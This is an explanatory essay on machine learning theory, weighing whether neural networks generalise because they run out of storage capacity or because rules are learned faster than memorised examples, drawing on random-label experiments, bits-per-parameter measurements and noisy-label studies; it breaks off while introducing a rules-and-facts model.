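# Capacity limits versus learning speed: why neural networks generalise instead of memorising

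## The question and the two explanations

A model generalises when it succeeds on examples that were absent from its training data. It memorises when it stores individual training examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and many networks have enough of them to store every training example. But they often learn the rule behind the examples, sometimes only after storing the examples first. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that the network runs out of storage and can fit the rest of the data only by learning the rule. The other is that the network learns the stored version and the rule at different rates, and whichever it learns faster shapes the outcome.

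Training starts from random weights. The training loss measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. Gradient descent lowers this loss step by step. At each step, the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples that the researchers held back from training. Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights.

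Very different settings of a network's weights can reach the same low training loss. For example, a network might be trained on some of the 12,769 possible sums in addition modulo 113, where the numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training sums individually, like a lookup table, and is no help on the rest. A generalising solution computes the addition, so it works on every sum. Both solutions can have high training accuracy, but only the generalising one has high test accuracy. A real network may contain some of each.

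### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on two versions of the same data, with the same training settings for both. One version had the correct labels, and in the other they replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by storing them. The smaller of their two data sets, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The results below come from runs without weight decay or artificially varied images. In these runs, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the correct labels.

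| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, correct labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

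The larger data set, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels on it. When trained on the correct labels, the network classified 59.80% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting correct ones. The networks also fitted CIFAR10 when random pixels replaced the images.

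So the ability to memorise does not by itself determine whether a network memorises. The small Inception network could memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, but when trained on correct labels it still classified about 86% of new images correctly. The three-layer perceptron had slightly more weights and also fitted its training data perfectly, but its test accuracy was only 52%. Weight decay does not explain Inception's accuracy either, since adding it raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%.

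### Storage, speed and cost

According to the capacity account, networks generalise because the data exceed what they can store. On this view, a network stores examples until it is full, and can then lower the loss further only by using structure that many examples share, which is the rule. With more storage, the same network would go on memorising. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) put the step from full storage to generalisation most plainly: a network that can no longer store examples individually is "forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". They offer this as one theory of double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as model size, data or training time grows. The rise comes near the interpolation threshold, where a model becomes just able to fit its training data perfectly.

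A network cannot hold more information about its examples than its weights can carry. This limit matters in practice for language models. Morris and colleagues cite a model of 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, over two hundred times as much. However, the random-label experiment shows that a shortage of storage is not necessary for generalisation, since the image classifiers generalised without one. A shortage could still be sufficient, and could be the actual cause wherever the data exceed what the network can store.

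On the learning-speed account, the outcome depends on whether the network learns the memorising or the generalising solution faster. Both develop during the same training run and reduce the same loss. Once one solution fits most of the training examples, little loss remains to drive learning of the other, so an early lead can decide the outcome. Memorisation time is the training time needed to fit the data by storing it, and generalisation time is the training time needed to reach high accuracy on unseen data. Memorisation time increases with the number of examples. If generalisation time stays about the same, a large enough data set makes the generalising solution faster to learn, even in a network that could have stored every example.

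Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, express both explanations in one inequality. They derive that a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, generalises when its generalisation time is shorter than its memorisation time. If the network can never finish storing the data, its memorisation time is infinite, so it generalises, and they call it capacity-constrained. If memorisation time is finite but longer than generalisation time, they attribute the outcome to learning speed. The disagreement is therefore quite narrow, concerning only whether the network lacks the capacity to memorise the data or would take too long to do so.

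The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the usual intuition for why a rule should be quicker to learn than a list. A rule covers many examples, so the weights behind it receive more frequent and more consistent updates than the weights behind an isolated fact. But rules are not always learned faster, and grokking is the standard counterexample. In grokking, training accuracy reaches its ceiling early, while test accuracy stays low until the network has trained for much longer.

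A third position, the solution-cost account, starts from regularisation, the general name for pressures such as weight decay that favour some solutions over others. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimises as

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the weight decay. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the penalty favours the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. A memorising solution needs larger weights for every example added, while a generalising solution does not, so beyond some amount of data the rule is cheaper. This account shares with the capacity account the idea of a limited budget, and with the learning-speed account the idea that the memorising solution can come first because it is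 quicker to learn. Speed then governs the order of events, and cost governs where training ends.

Its weakness is that networks also generalise without weight decay, as Zhang and colleagues' classifiers did. Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent probably has a similar bias. Linear models support this, since Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data. But they also show that this explains little, because smaller weights do not always go with better generalisation. Preprocessing the images in a set of handwritten digits halved the test error, even though it raised the size of the smallest fitting solution from about 220 to 390. The comparison is loose because the two sizes belong to different representations of the images.

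### Three meanings of "capacity"

Much of the dispute arises because researchers use the word "capacity" for different things. In the strictest sense, capacity is the most information about arbitrary data that a given network can store under any setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples, where d is the number of values in each input. Their construction uses d weights to project the examples onto a line and n weights to place one threshold just below each projected example. The unit with the lowest threshold then responds to every example, the next unit to all but the lowest example, and so on. The last n weights scale these responses, and one can solve for them in order, choosing the first to match the lowest example's label, the second to correct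 the output for the next example, and so on. For CIFAR10, with the images cropped as in their experiments, the total is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

Training may fall far short of that. Effective capacity is the amount of arbitrary data that a network fits under a particular training procedure and training length. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 republication of Zhang and colleagues' paper, informally describes it as the size of the set of models that the learning procedure can reach. Most published measurements of capacity are of this kind. Morris and colleagues, who measure stored information in bits, define capacity through a training algorithm and note that their figures are therefore lower bounds.

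Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why experiments with random labels rule out a once-plausible explanation of why large networks generalise, namely that their effective capacity is small. The idea was that gradient descent might reach only a simple subset of the models a large network can express. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is close to the error on new data if the set of available models is simple enough. With random labels, test error is bound to be high, so if the reachable set were simple, training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. They add that this contradicts no theorem, because the theory promises good generalisation for simple sets of models without saying that complex sets must fail, though it leaves the success of these networks unexplained.

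Effective capacity also rises with training time, which makes the two main explanations easy to confuse. If a network stores examples slowly and training stops early, its measured effective capacity will be low however much its weights could hold. That measurement is equally consistent with the network having too little room to memorise the examples and with it memorising them too slowly.

"Capacity" can also mean what a network can fit under a penalty on its weights, such as weight decay. AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random CIFAR10 labels without weight decay but failed to converge on them with it. The penalty removed none of the network's weights, so in principle it could still memorise as much as before. The penalty on the memorising solution may have outweighed the benefit of a better fit, or it may have disrupted training in some other way. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.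 Inception and the perceptrons fitted the random labels even with weight decay, so the effect depends on the network.

### What each account predicts

Experimenters can enlarge the network, add data, train for much longer, or change only how fast the network learns one of the two solutions. Several of the predictions concern the data diversity threshold, the number of distinct training items or tasks above which a network generalises instead of memorising.

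| Test | Capacity account | Learning-speed account | Solution-cost account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the network | Memorising takes over once the data fit into storage | Memorising takes over only at a size where it becomes faster than generalising, if there is one | No fixed prediction; the outcome changes only if size alters which solution is cheaper |
| Add data | Generalising begins once the data exceed storage | Generalising begins once storing the data takes longer than learning the rule, possibly far below full storage | Generalising wins once it is the cheaper solution, whatever the exact strength of the penalty |
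| Train much longer | Generalisation lasts if the data exceed storage; otherwise memorising can catch up | The early winner may be temporary, because the slower solution can go on developing | Training ends at the cheaper solution, whichever came first |
| Change the speed of one solution only | The threshold stays where it was | The threshold moves | The timing changes; the end point does not |

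Adding data is the most common experiment but the least informative, because all three accounts predict that more data makes a network more likely to learn the rule instead of memorising. They differ only on how much data it takes for that change to happen, and comparing this amount with the network's storage capacity requires measuring that capacity separately.

Enlarging the network is a sharper test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) spells out the capacity account's prediction that grokking should begin only once a network's capacity exceeds the data set, since a smaller network has no room to memorise first. The learning-speed account predicts that grokking should begin at the size where memorisation time drops below generalisation time, because gradient descent may not find a memorising solution even if one exists. Network size affects capacity and both learning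 times together, so distinguishing the two predictions requires measuring all three separately.

Longer training mainly tests claims about which solution a network ends up with. Learning speed alone determines which solution the network learns first, but something else must determine which one it keeps. Proponents of the learning-speed account therefore usually add another factor when they explain late changes. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, for example, a network that has learned the rule loses it only if a penalty acts on the weights behind it.

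Changing how fast the network learns one solution separates the two accounts most clearly, because it leaves storage unchanged. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this with the generalising circuit (a circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation). They scaled down the gradient to certain weights in the circuit, so that these weights changed more slowly during training. This altered neither the architecture nor the output for any given setting of the weights. If the threshold depends on storage alone, it should not move. If it depends on which solution the network learns faster, the network should now need more varied data before it generalises.

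Slowing the generalising solution is a clearer test than slowing memorisation. Slower memorising also reduces what the network can store within a fixed training run, so a defender of the capacity account could attribute the result to lower effective capacity. Testing the solution-cost account also requires a long run, because its prediction is about the end of training and a threshold measured early could shift from timing alone. A clear result would apply only to the network tested, since, according to Nguyen and Reddy, whether capacity or speed is the binding constraint depends on the architecture.

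## Measuring how much a network can store

Testing the capacity account requires measuring separately how much a network can store. Morris and colleagues measured this for language models, then trained the same kinds of model on more text than the models could hold. Their results are the strongest evidence for the capacity account.

### Counting memorised information in bits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in a sequence x gives p(x), the probability of the whole sequence. A compression program can use these probabilities to encode the sequence in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so sequences that the model predicts better take fewer bits.

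A short encoding does not prove that the model has stored the sequence. A model trained on English can encode an ordinary new sentence cheaply, because it has learned vocabulary and grammar. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the data. They define unintended memorisation as the bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

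unintended memorisation of x = max(0, bits under the reference model − bits under the trained model)

If the reference model needs 250 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 40, the trained model has memorised 210 bits about it. If the trained model needs 260 bits, the sentence counts as zero. The total for the data set is the sum of these amounts over all the training examples.

With real text, the answer depends on the choice of reference model, since no model captures English exactly. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by using random data, drawing each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A model with no stored information about a sequence can do no better on average than to give each token a probability of 1/2,048, which requires 11 bits per token. Their sequences were 64 tokens long, so each one contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As with random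 labels, if a model can encode a sequence in fewer bits, the difference must be information it stored about that sequence. For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs only 64 bits for the whole sequence, so it has memorised the other 640.

### The plateau

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers from scratch on sets of random sequences of increasing size. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters (weights). Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. The models memorised small sets completely, so the total amount memorised at first grew with the size of the set, then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took each model's highest total as its capacity. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

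At that rate, a model with a million parameters holds about 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 of the random sequences. If its training set contains 20,000 sequences, it can memorise only about a quarter of the information in them.

This limit is far below the 16 bits of memory that each parameter occupied in most of the models. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of 9%.

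A much older result suggests why. The simplest neural network, a perceptron with a single layer, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs one of two labels depending on whether the sum is positive. Geometrically, it divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, present the question that the information theorist Thomas Cover asked about it: if N random points receive random labels, what is the probability that a hyperplane can separate the two classes? There are 2^N ways to label the points. For a perceptron with d weights and points in no special arrangement, the number of labellings it can produce is

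C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

Up to N = d, this equals 2^N, so the perceptron can fit any labels. At N = 2d, the sum contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients of 2d − 1, so the perceptron can fit half of all labellings. For large d, it can fit almost every labelling of slightly fewer than 2d points and almost none of slightly more. Each label carries one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. This holds even if every weight has unlimited precision, because the limit comes from the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the points.

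The two figures are not directly comparable, because Cover's limit takes into account every possible setting of the weights, while 3.6 bits is an effective capacity reached in a million steps of training.

### How training affects the measurement

Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised less of the two largest sets of random sequences (4 million and 8 million sequences) than the plateau would suggest. They expected the totals to keep rising with more training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, identify the general problem that a larger data set gets fewer passes when every run has the same number of steps. With 2,048 sequences per step, a million steps go through a set of 5,100 sequences about 400,000 times, but a set of 8 million only about 250 times.

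Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how storage depends on the length of training. They trained a model with 2.2 million parameters on the same kind of 704-bit sequences. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last figure is close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision, and at that point doubling the length of training added only a few per cent. Storage therefore seems to have a ceiling, but a short run can fall well below it. Tan and colleagues warn that a measurement taken while storage is still rising "mixes the storage limit with the speed of optimization".

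They also found that the amount stored depends on where the parameters are, as well as how many there are. Most of their experiments used adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. They compared adapters of about 37,000 parameters in different parts of the same model. An adapter on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter. An adapter on the MLP layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06.

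In another test, a larger adapter on a model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single number that scales the model's outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. With the scale fixed, the model could not give any token a probability above about 2%, so it could not make confident predictions however much information the adapter held. A low measurement therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has reached its storage capacity.

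Measurements with facts instead of random tokens give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of fictional people, each with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. These details amount to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum was only about 1 bit per parameter.

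Differences between architectures also depended on the length of training. Removing all the MLP layers had no effect on capacity after 1,000 presentations, but after 100 it reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Without those layers, the network could store as much per parameter but took longer to do so. Someone who ran only the shorter training might have concluded that attention layers have less capacity.

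Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of models trained at 16-bit precision to 8 bits, which left the stored facts almost intact. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues also used random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". For each data set, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. They tuned the training settings thoroughly and showed the transformer each fact up to 40,000 times. A transformer only 19 units wide learned all 49,920 facts in the largest data set. Each object was one of 16,640 possibilities, so identifying it takes about 14 bits, and the data set contained about 700,000 bits.

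In this example, the number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on which parameters one counts. The transformer had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which assigns a list of numbers to each subject, object and relation. Dividing the stored information by those alone gives about 150 bits per parameter. Including the table's 316,000 parameters gives about 2.2. For their six largest data sets, Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters.

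| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51 at 16-bit precision, 3.83 at 32-bit |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random token sequences | 3.04 to 3.95, rising with training |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | About 1 at 100 presentations, about 2 at 1,000 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 on the six largest data sets |
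| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Cover's result for the perceptron | Random binary labels | 2, for the best possible weights |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the estimates of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Morris and colleagues as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. This range is precise enough for rough comparisons, such as whether a language model could have stored its whole training text, but too wide to predict exactly how much data will fill a particular network. Song and Ye's lower figure also shows that a rate measured in one set-up may be several times too high for another. Morris and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they measured capacity and generalisation in the same family of models, with similar training.

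### When the text exceeds the capacity

In the second part of their study, Morris and colleagues replaced the random sequences with 64-token passages of web text, after removing duplicates. Text has learnable structure, so a model can lower its loss either by storing passages or by generalising. They used two kinds of reference model. One had the same number of parameters as the model under test but was trained on all the text. The other was the best predictor they had, which could be much larger.

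On text, unintended memorisation measured against the larger reference model rose as the data set grew and then fell. On random sequences, it levelled off and stayed level for all but the largest sets. Morris and colleagues attribute the fall to the models beginning to generalise.

Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. A small model that predicts ordinary text less well than the large reference model may still have stored some details of a passage, but if these only narrow the gap between the two models, the formula counts them as zero. Tan and colleagues had the same problem with random sequences. When they gave adapters several times more data than the adapters could hold, the measured total sometimes fell to zero, even though the adapters could have partly learned the sequences.

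A test that does not depend on a reference model also supports Morris and colleagues' interpretation. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the rest. Models with very small training sets reproduced every training passage. As the training set grew, the share they reproduced fell until it was almost the same as for passages they had never been trained on. The passages that the models could still complete were therefore probably ones that anyone who knows English text well could predict.

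Morris and colleagues then compared the point at which generalisation begins with capacity. They used the reference model to express the size of each text data set in bits and divided this by the model's capacity, as estimated from the random sequences. As the ratio approached 1, the loss on unseen text rose. Once the data exceeded capacity, it fell rapidly. This is double descent, with the size of the data set as the quantity that varies. (The caption of the relevant plot refers to synthetic bitstrings, although the discussion treats it as a result about text.)

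Morris and colleagues suggest that a shortage of space forces a model to share information between examples. The modular sums from the previous section show how sharing would save space. Half of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 have about 6,400 answers. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, or 6.8 bits, so the full list takes up about 43,500 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need about 12,000 parameters to store it. A network with fewer parameters could fit all the answers only by using some regularity in them. The rule for computing the sums takes up the same space however many sums there are, so it saves more space with each sum added.

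The abstract of the paper's first version stated that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. The version published in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits this from its abstract but keeps the claim that unintended memorisation decreases as models begin to generalise. The new wording fits the experiment better, because grokking is delayed generalisation within a single training run, and the experiment compares models trained on different amounts of data.

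### Does a full network have to generalise?

The match between the two thresholds is impressive because one comes from random tokens and the other from real text. It is good evidence that the capacity measured on random tokens carries over to text. It is weaker evidence that running out of capacity causes generalisation, because the match is a correlation and follows partly from the definitions. Double descent peaks near the interpolation threshold, which is roughly where the data fill the model's capacity. If the measured capacity carries over to text, the two thresholds should therefore lie close together whatever makes the test loss fall afterwards.

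The learning-speed account also predicts a threshold near capacity in many cases. Basareh and colleagues found that training slowed dramatically as they reduced a network towards the smallest size that could hold the data, so memorisation time rises steeply before the network is full. Suppose that learning the general patterns in text takes a fairly long time. Memorisation would take longer than that only when the data had nearly filled the network, so the change to generalisation would come just short of full capacity. The capacity estimates are so uncertain that an experiment varying only the amount of data could hardly distinguish this from a change at capacity itself.

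Enlarging the model does not separate capacity from learning speed either, because in earlier work cited by Basareh and colleagues, larger language models also memorised their training data faster. Morris and colleagues did not try changing learning speed alone, which would be a more decisive test.

A less convincing objection to their result is that larger data sets received fewer passes in training, so perhaps the models generalised only because they had seen each passage too few times to memorise it. But a data set of random sequences just large enough to fill a model with a million parameters received about 400,000 passes. Text carries fewer bits per token, so more passages fit, but even a data set with a hundred times as many would have received about 4,000 passes. That is four times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach 2 bits per parameter. A shortage of passes could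 affect the largest data sets, but it probably does not explain where generalisation begins.

A more serious difficulty for the capacity account is its claim that a network is "forced" to find the rule when it runs out of space. The network could instead fit the training data badly. Basareh and colleagues' experiments include a case of this. Besides random facts, they used two kinds of data set with regularities. In one, every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. In the other, one of the three relations followed from the other two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". A network that uses such regularities has less to store, so a narrower one should be enough.

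When Basareh and colleagues tuned the training settings thoroughly, regular facts required narrower networks than random facts did for data sets of 360 facts or more. But when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step), regular facts required the same width as random ones. Slightly narrower networks, which had too little effective capacity for the full list, could have fitted the data by using the regularities but failed to fit all the facts. So networks can save space by sharing information between examples, as Morris and colleagues suggest, but a shortage of space does not guarantee that they will. Here, it depended on the training procedure. The evidence is indirect, because Basareh and colleagues measured accuracy on the training facts and did not test whether the networks could work out missing ones.

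### Very small models: arithmetic against facts

If limited storage promotes generalisation, a model too small to memorise its training data should do better on new examples than a large one. Barron and White (2025) report this pattern in a workshop paper, *Too Big to Think*. They trained four transformers of different sizes on addition and subtraction with the numbers 0 to 9, leaving out 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5 and using the other 196 expressions. In separate experiments, they trained the models on 50 statements about capital cities, which follow no rule, and on both tasks together. The models answered each of the four missing expressions ten times.

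| Parameters (arithmetic task) | Missing expressions, arithmetic only | Capitals recalled, facts only | Missing expressions, both tasks | Capitals recalled, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

On the separate tasks, only the smallest model solved the missing expressions, and only the larger models learned the capitals. The second-smallest model solved a couple of the missing additions early in training but could no longer do so after 5,000 steps. The largest still solved none after 1.5 million steps. The pattern held when Barron and White gave all the models the same weight decay and removed dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They conclude that limited capacity forces a small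 model to learn the underlying structure, while a large one can rely on memory.

The tasks are very small, though, and the test of generalisation depends on one pair of numbers. Barron and White checked the models every 250 steps, using a test that included the missing expressions, and reported the best result from the whole run. This makes occasional success look stable. The smallest model reached a perfect score several times, but it had not learned arithmetic in general. On numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and under 5% of the new subtractions. They describe its behaviour as narrow extrapolation within the range of its training data.

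It is also unclear whether the smallest model was short of space. The addition and subtraction expressions each have 19 possible answers, so each answer carries about 4.2 bits and all 196 carry about 830. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's 1,460 parameters could store more than 5,000 bits, about six times what the answers require. Even at Song and Ye's rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, the model could store all the answers.

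Perhaps neither rate applies to a model this small, since Morris and colleagues' smallest model was about 70 times larger. The failure on capitals also suggests this. The version of the smallest model used for that task had 1,930 parameters, enough to store about 6,900 bits at the higher rate. The fifty statements contain considerably less information, since each has at most 24 characters and they share much of their wording, yet the model learned only a few of them in 30,000 steps. It may have had too little room or stored facts too slowly. If it stored facts too slowly, it may also have stored sums too slowly, and the arithmetic result would then fit the learning-speed account equally well.

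Training on both tasks gives the clearest evidence against the idea that a full network must generalise. The smallest model had far more to learn than before, which the capacity account would suggest pushed it harder to use the rule for arithmetic. Instead, its accuracy fell to 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction, and it solved none of the missing expressions. The second-smallest model also seemed short of space, since it forgot some capitals and made mistakes on sums it had already learned. Barron and White observe that this shortage should have pushed it towards the rule, but it did not solve the missing expressions either.

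## Training on data that mix rules with noise or exceptions

Most real data contain both regularities and exceptions. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", but anyone who knows this rule must still memorise "went". A network can fit such data completely only by both generalising and memorising, which the capacity and learning-speed accounts tend to treat as rivals. Barron and White's smallest model failed when it had to learn arithmetic and capital cities together, but larger networks often succeed at such combinations. Researchers usually study this by taking examples that follow a rule and corrupting some, so that a network can fit the corrupted ones only by memorising them.

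### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, extended Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment to mixed data. In CIFAR10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they replaced either the images with random noise or the labels with random ones, sometimes for only part of the training set. A network that stored every example separately should fit the real and the corrupted examples at about the same rate.

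Networks trained on a mix of real and random labels fitted the real ones first. When 20% to 80% of the training labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of held-out images that lay so close to a boundary between classes that an unnoticeable change to the pixels altered the network's answer. This share rose as the networks fitted the random labels, so storing exceptions made the networks' functions more complicated.

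In another test, they trained a network 100 times, each time for one pass through the data from new random weights, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, error rates differed between examples no more than chance would produce. The network had evidently found the same patterns in the real data on each run, and some images fitted these patterns better than others.

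Shrinking the network or adding data slowed training on both kinds of data, but slowed it more when some of the images were noise. The learning-speed account depends on this difference, because more data can favour the rule only if memorisation time grows faster than generalisation time.

More recent measurements complicate this slightly. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained wide convolutional networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed the formula

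passes = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. The value of b was about 75,000 in every condition, while a was about 10 for correct labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. Larger data sets therefore needed fewer passes, even with random labels, whereas Arpit and colleagues had found that they needed more. But each pass through a larger data set also takes longer. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of images processed, an + b. Between the smallest and the largest data set, this total rises about tenfold for random labels (from 180,000 to 1.8 million) and about 5.5-fold for correct ones (from 107,000 to 590,000). Memorisation time still grows with the data, and it grows faster than the time needed to fit correct labels.

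The order can also reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 with some wrong answers, using the whole training set for every update. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. Liu and Lu attribute this to the wrong answers being a minority, because each update improved the fit more per example for the minority.

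The reported evidence for the same effect on MNIST is weak. After the first update, the network's answers matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. But a network that misclassifies 97% of images would match randomly chosen wrong labels on about one-ninth of those images, or 10.8% of the total, without memorising anything. After the second update, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones. The reversal may therefore be limited to tasks like modular addition, where the rule takes a long time to learn.

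### Regularisation and effective capacity

Arpit and colleagues also tested whether regularisation affects memorising and generalising equally. They trained separate networks on correct and on random CIFAR10 labels, with several regularisers at different strengths. Dropout greatly reduced the share of random labels that the networks fitted, with little loss of accuracy on real images. It worked best when combined with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on images altered to mislead it. Arpit and colleagues conclude that regularisers limit how fast networks memorise.

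One could equally say that dropout reduced the networks' effective capacity, which depends on training time as well as storage. Arpit and colleagues define it formally, for a learning algorithm A, as the set of functions h that A can produce from any data set D:

EC(A) = { h : h is a possible result of running A on some data set D }

Here A includes the whole training procedure, so training the same network for 200 passes instead of 100 counts as a different algorithm.

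The definition of effective capacity covers all data sets at once, so a network has the same effective capacity whether its training labels are correct or random. Arpit and colleagues conclude that any explanation of why it generalises from correct labels but memorises random ones has to take the data into account.

### Larger networks memorise faster

Larger language models also memorise their training text faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of text. They counted how many times a model had to see each example before its most probable next token was correct for 90% of the training text. Larger models needed fewer repetitions, even when all the models had the same learning rate. Larger models also predicted more of the training text correctly before their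 predictions on new text began to worsen.

Tirumala and colleagues call this measure "exact memorization", but acknowledge that it is the same as accuracy on the training text, so the result could partly mean that larger models learn general patterns faster. Models trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one were an exception. The smaller ones were faster at first, and the larger ones overtook them only at an accuracy of about 60% to 70%.

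In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), Speicher, Khan and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by training models repeatedly on strings of random letters. The models first learned which letters occurred and guessed among them, and only later memorised which letter came at each position. Larger models within the same family tended to memorise the strings faster. Song and Ye later fitted a formula for the time taken to memorise random labels.

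The trend may not continue at every scale. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of a set of documents after six passes, while two models with 70 billion memorised 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion parameters memorised more slowly than the 70-billion ones, although it had memorised over 10% of the comparison documents before the experiment began.

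Larger networks usually memorise faster, but they do not necessarily learn the rule less well. Arpit and colleagues found that when part of the MNIST training data was noise, networks had to be larger to reach their best accuracy on held-out images than when the data was clean. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without interfering with what it learns from the real images. They found the same pattern with noise images on CIFAR10, but not with random CIFAR10 labels.

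### A solvable model of rules and facts

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical model in which extra capacity does exactly this. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. A hidden list of weights w*, called the teacher, defines the rule, and a share ε of the examples are "facts" with random labels:

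label = sign(w* · x) with probability 1 − ε, or +1 or −1 at random with probability ε

The learner receives n labelled examples but no information about which ones are facts. About half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so only about ε/2 of the examples contradict it.

Farné and colleagues calculate two errors for the trained model. The memorisation error is the share of the facts that it labels wrongly. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it disagrees with the teacher. Most earlier theory on noisy labels considered only the generalisation error and treated fitting noise as harmless at best. Here, a model succeeds only if both errors are low. The calculations apply when d and n are both very large, with a fixed ratio α = n/d.

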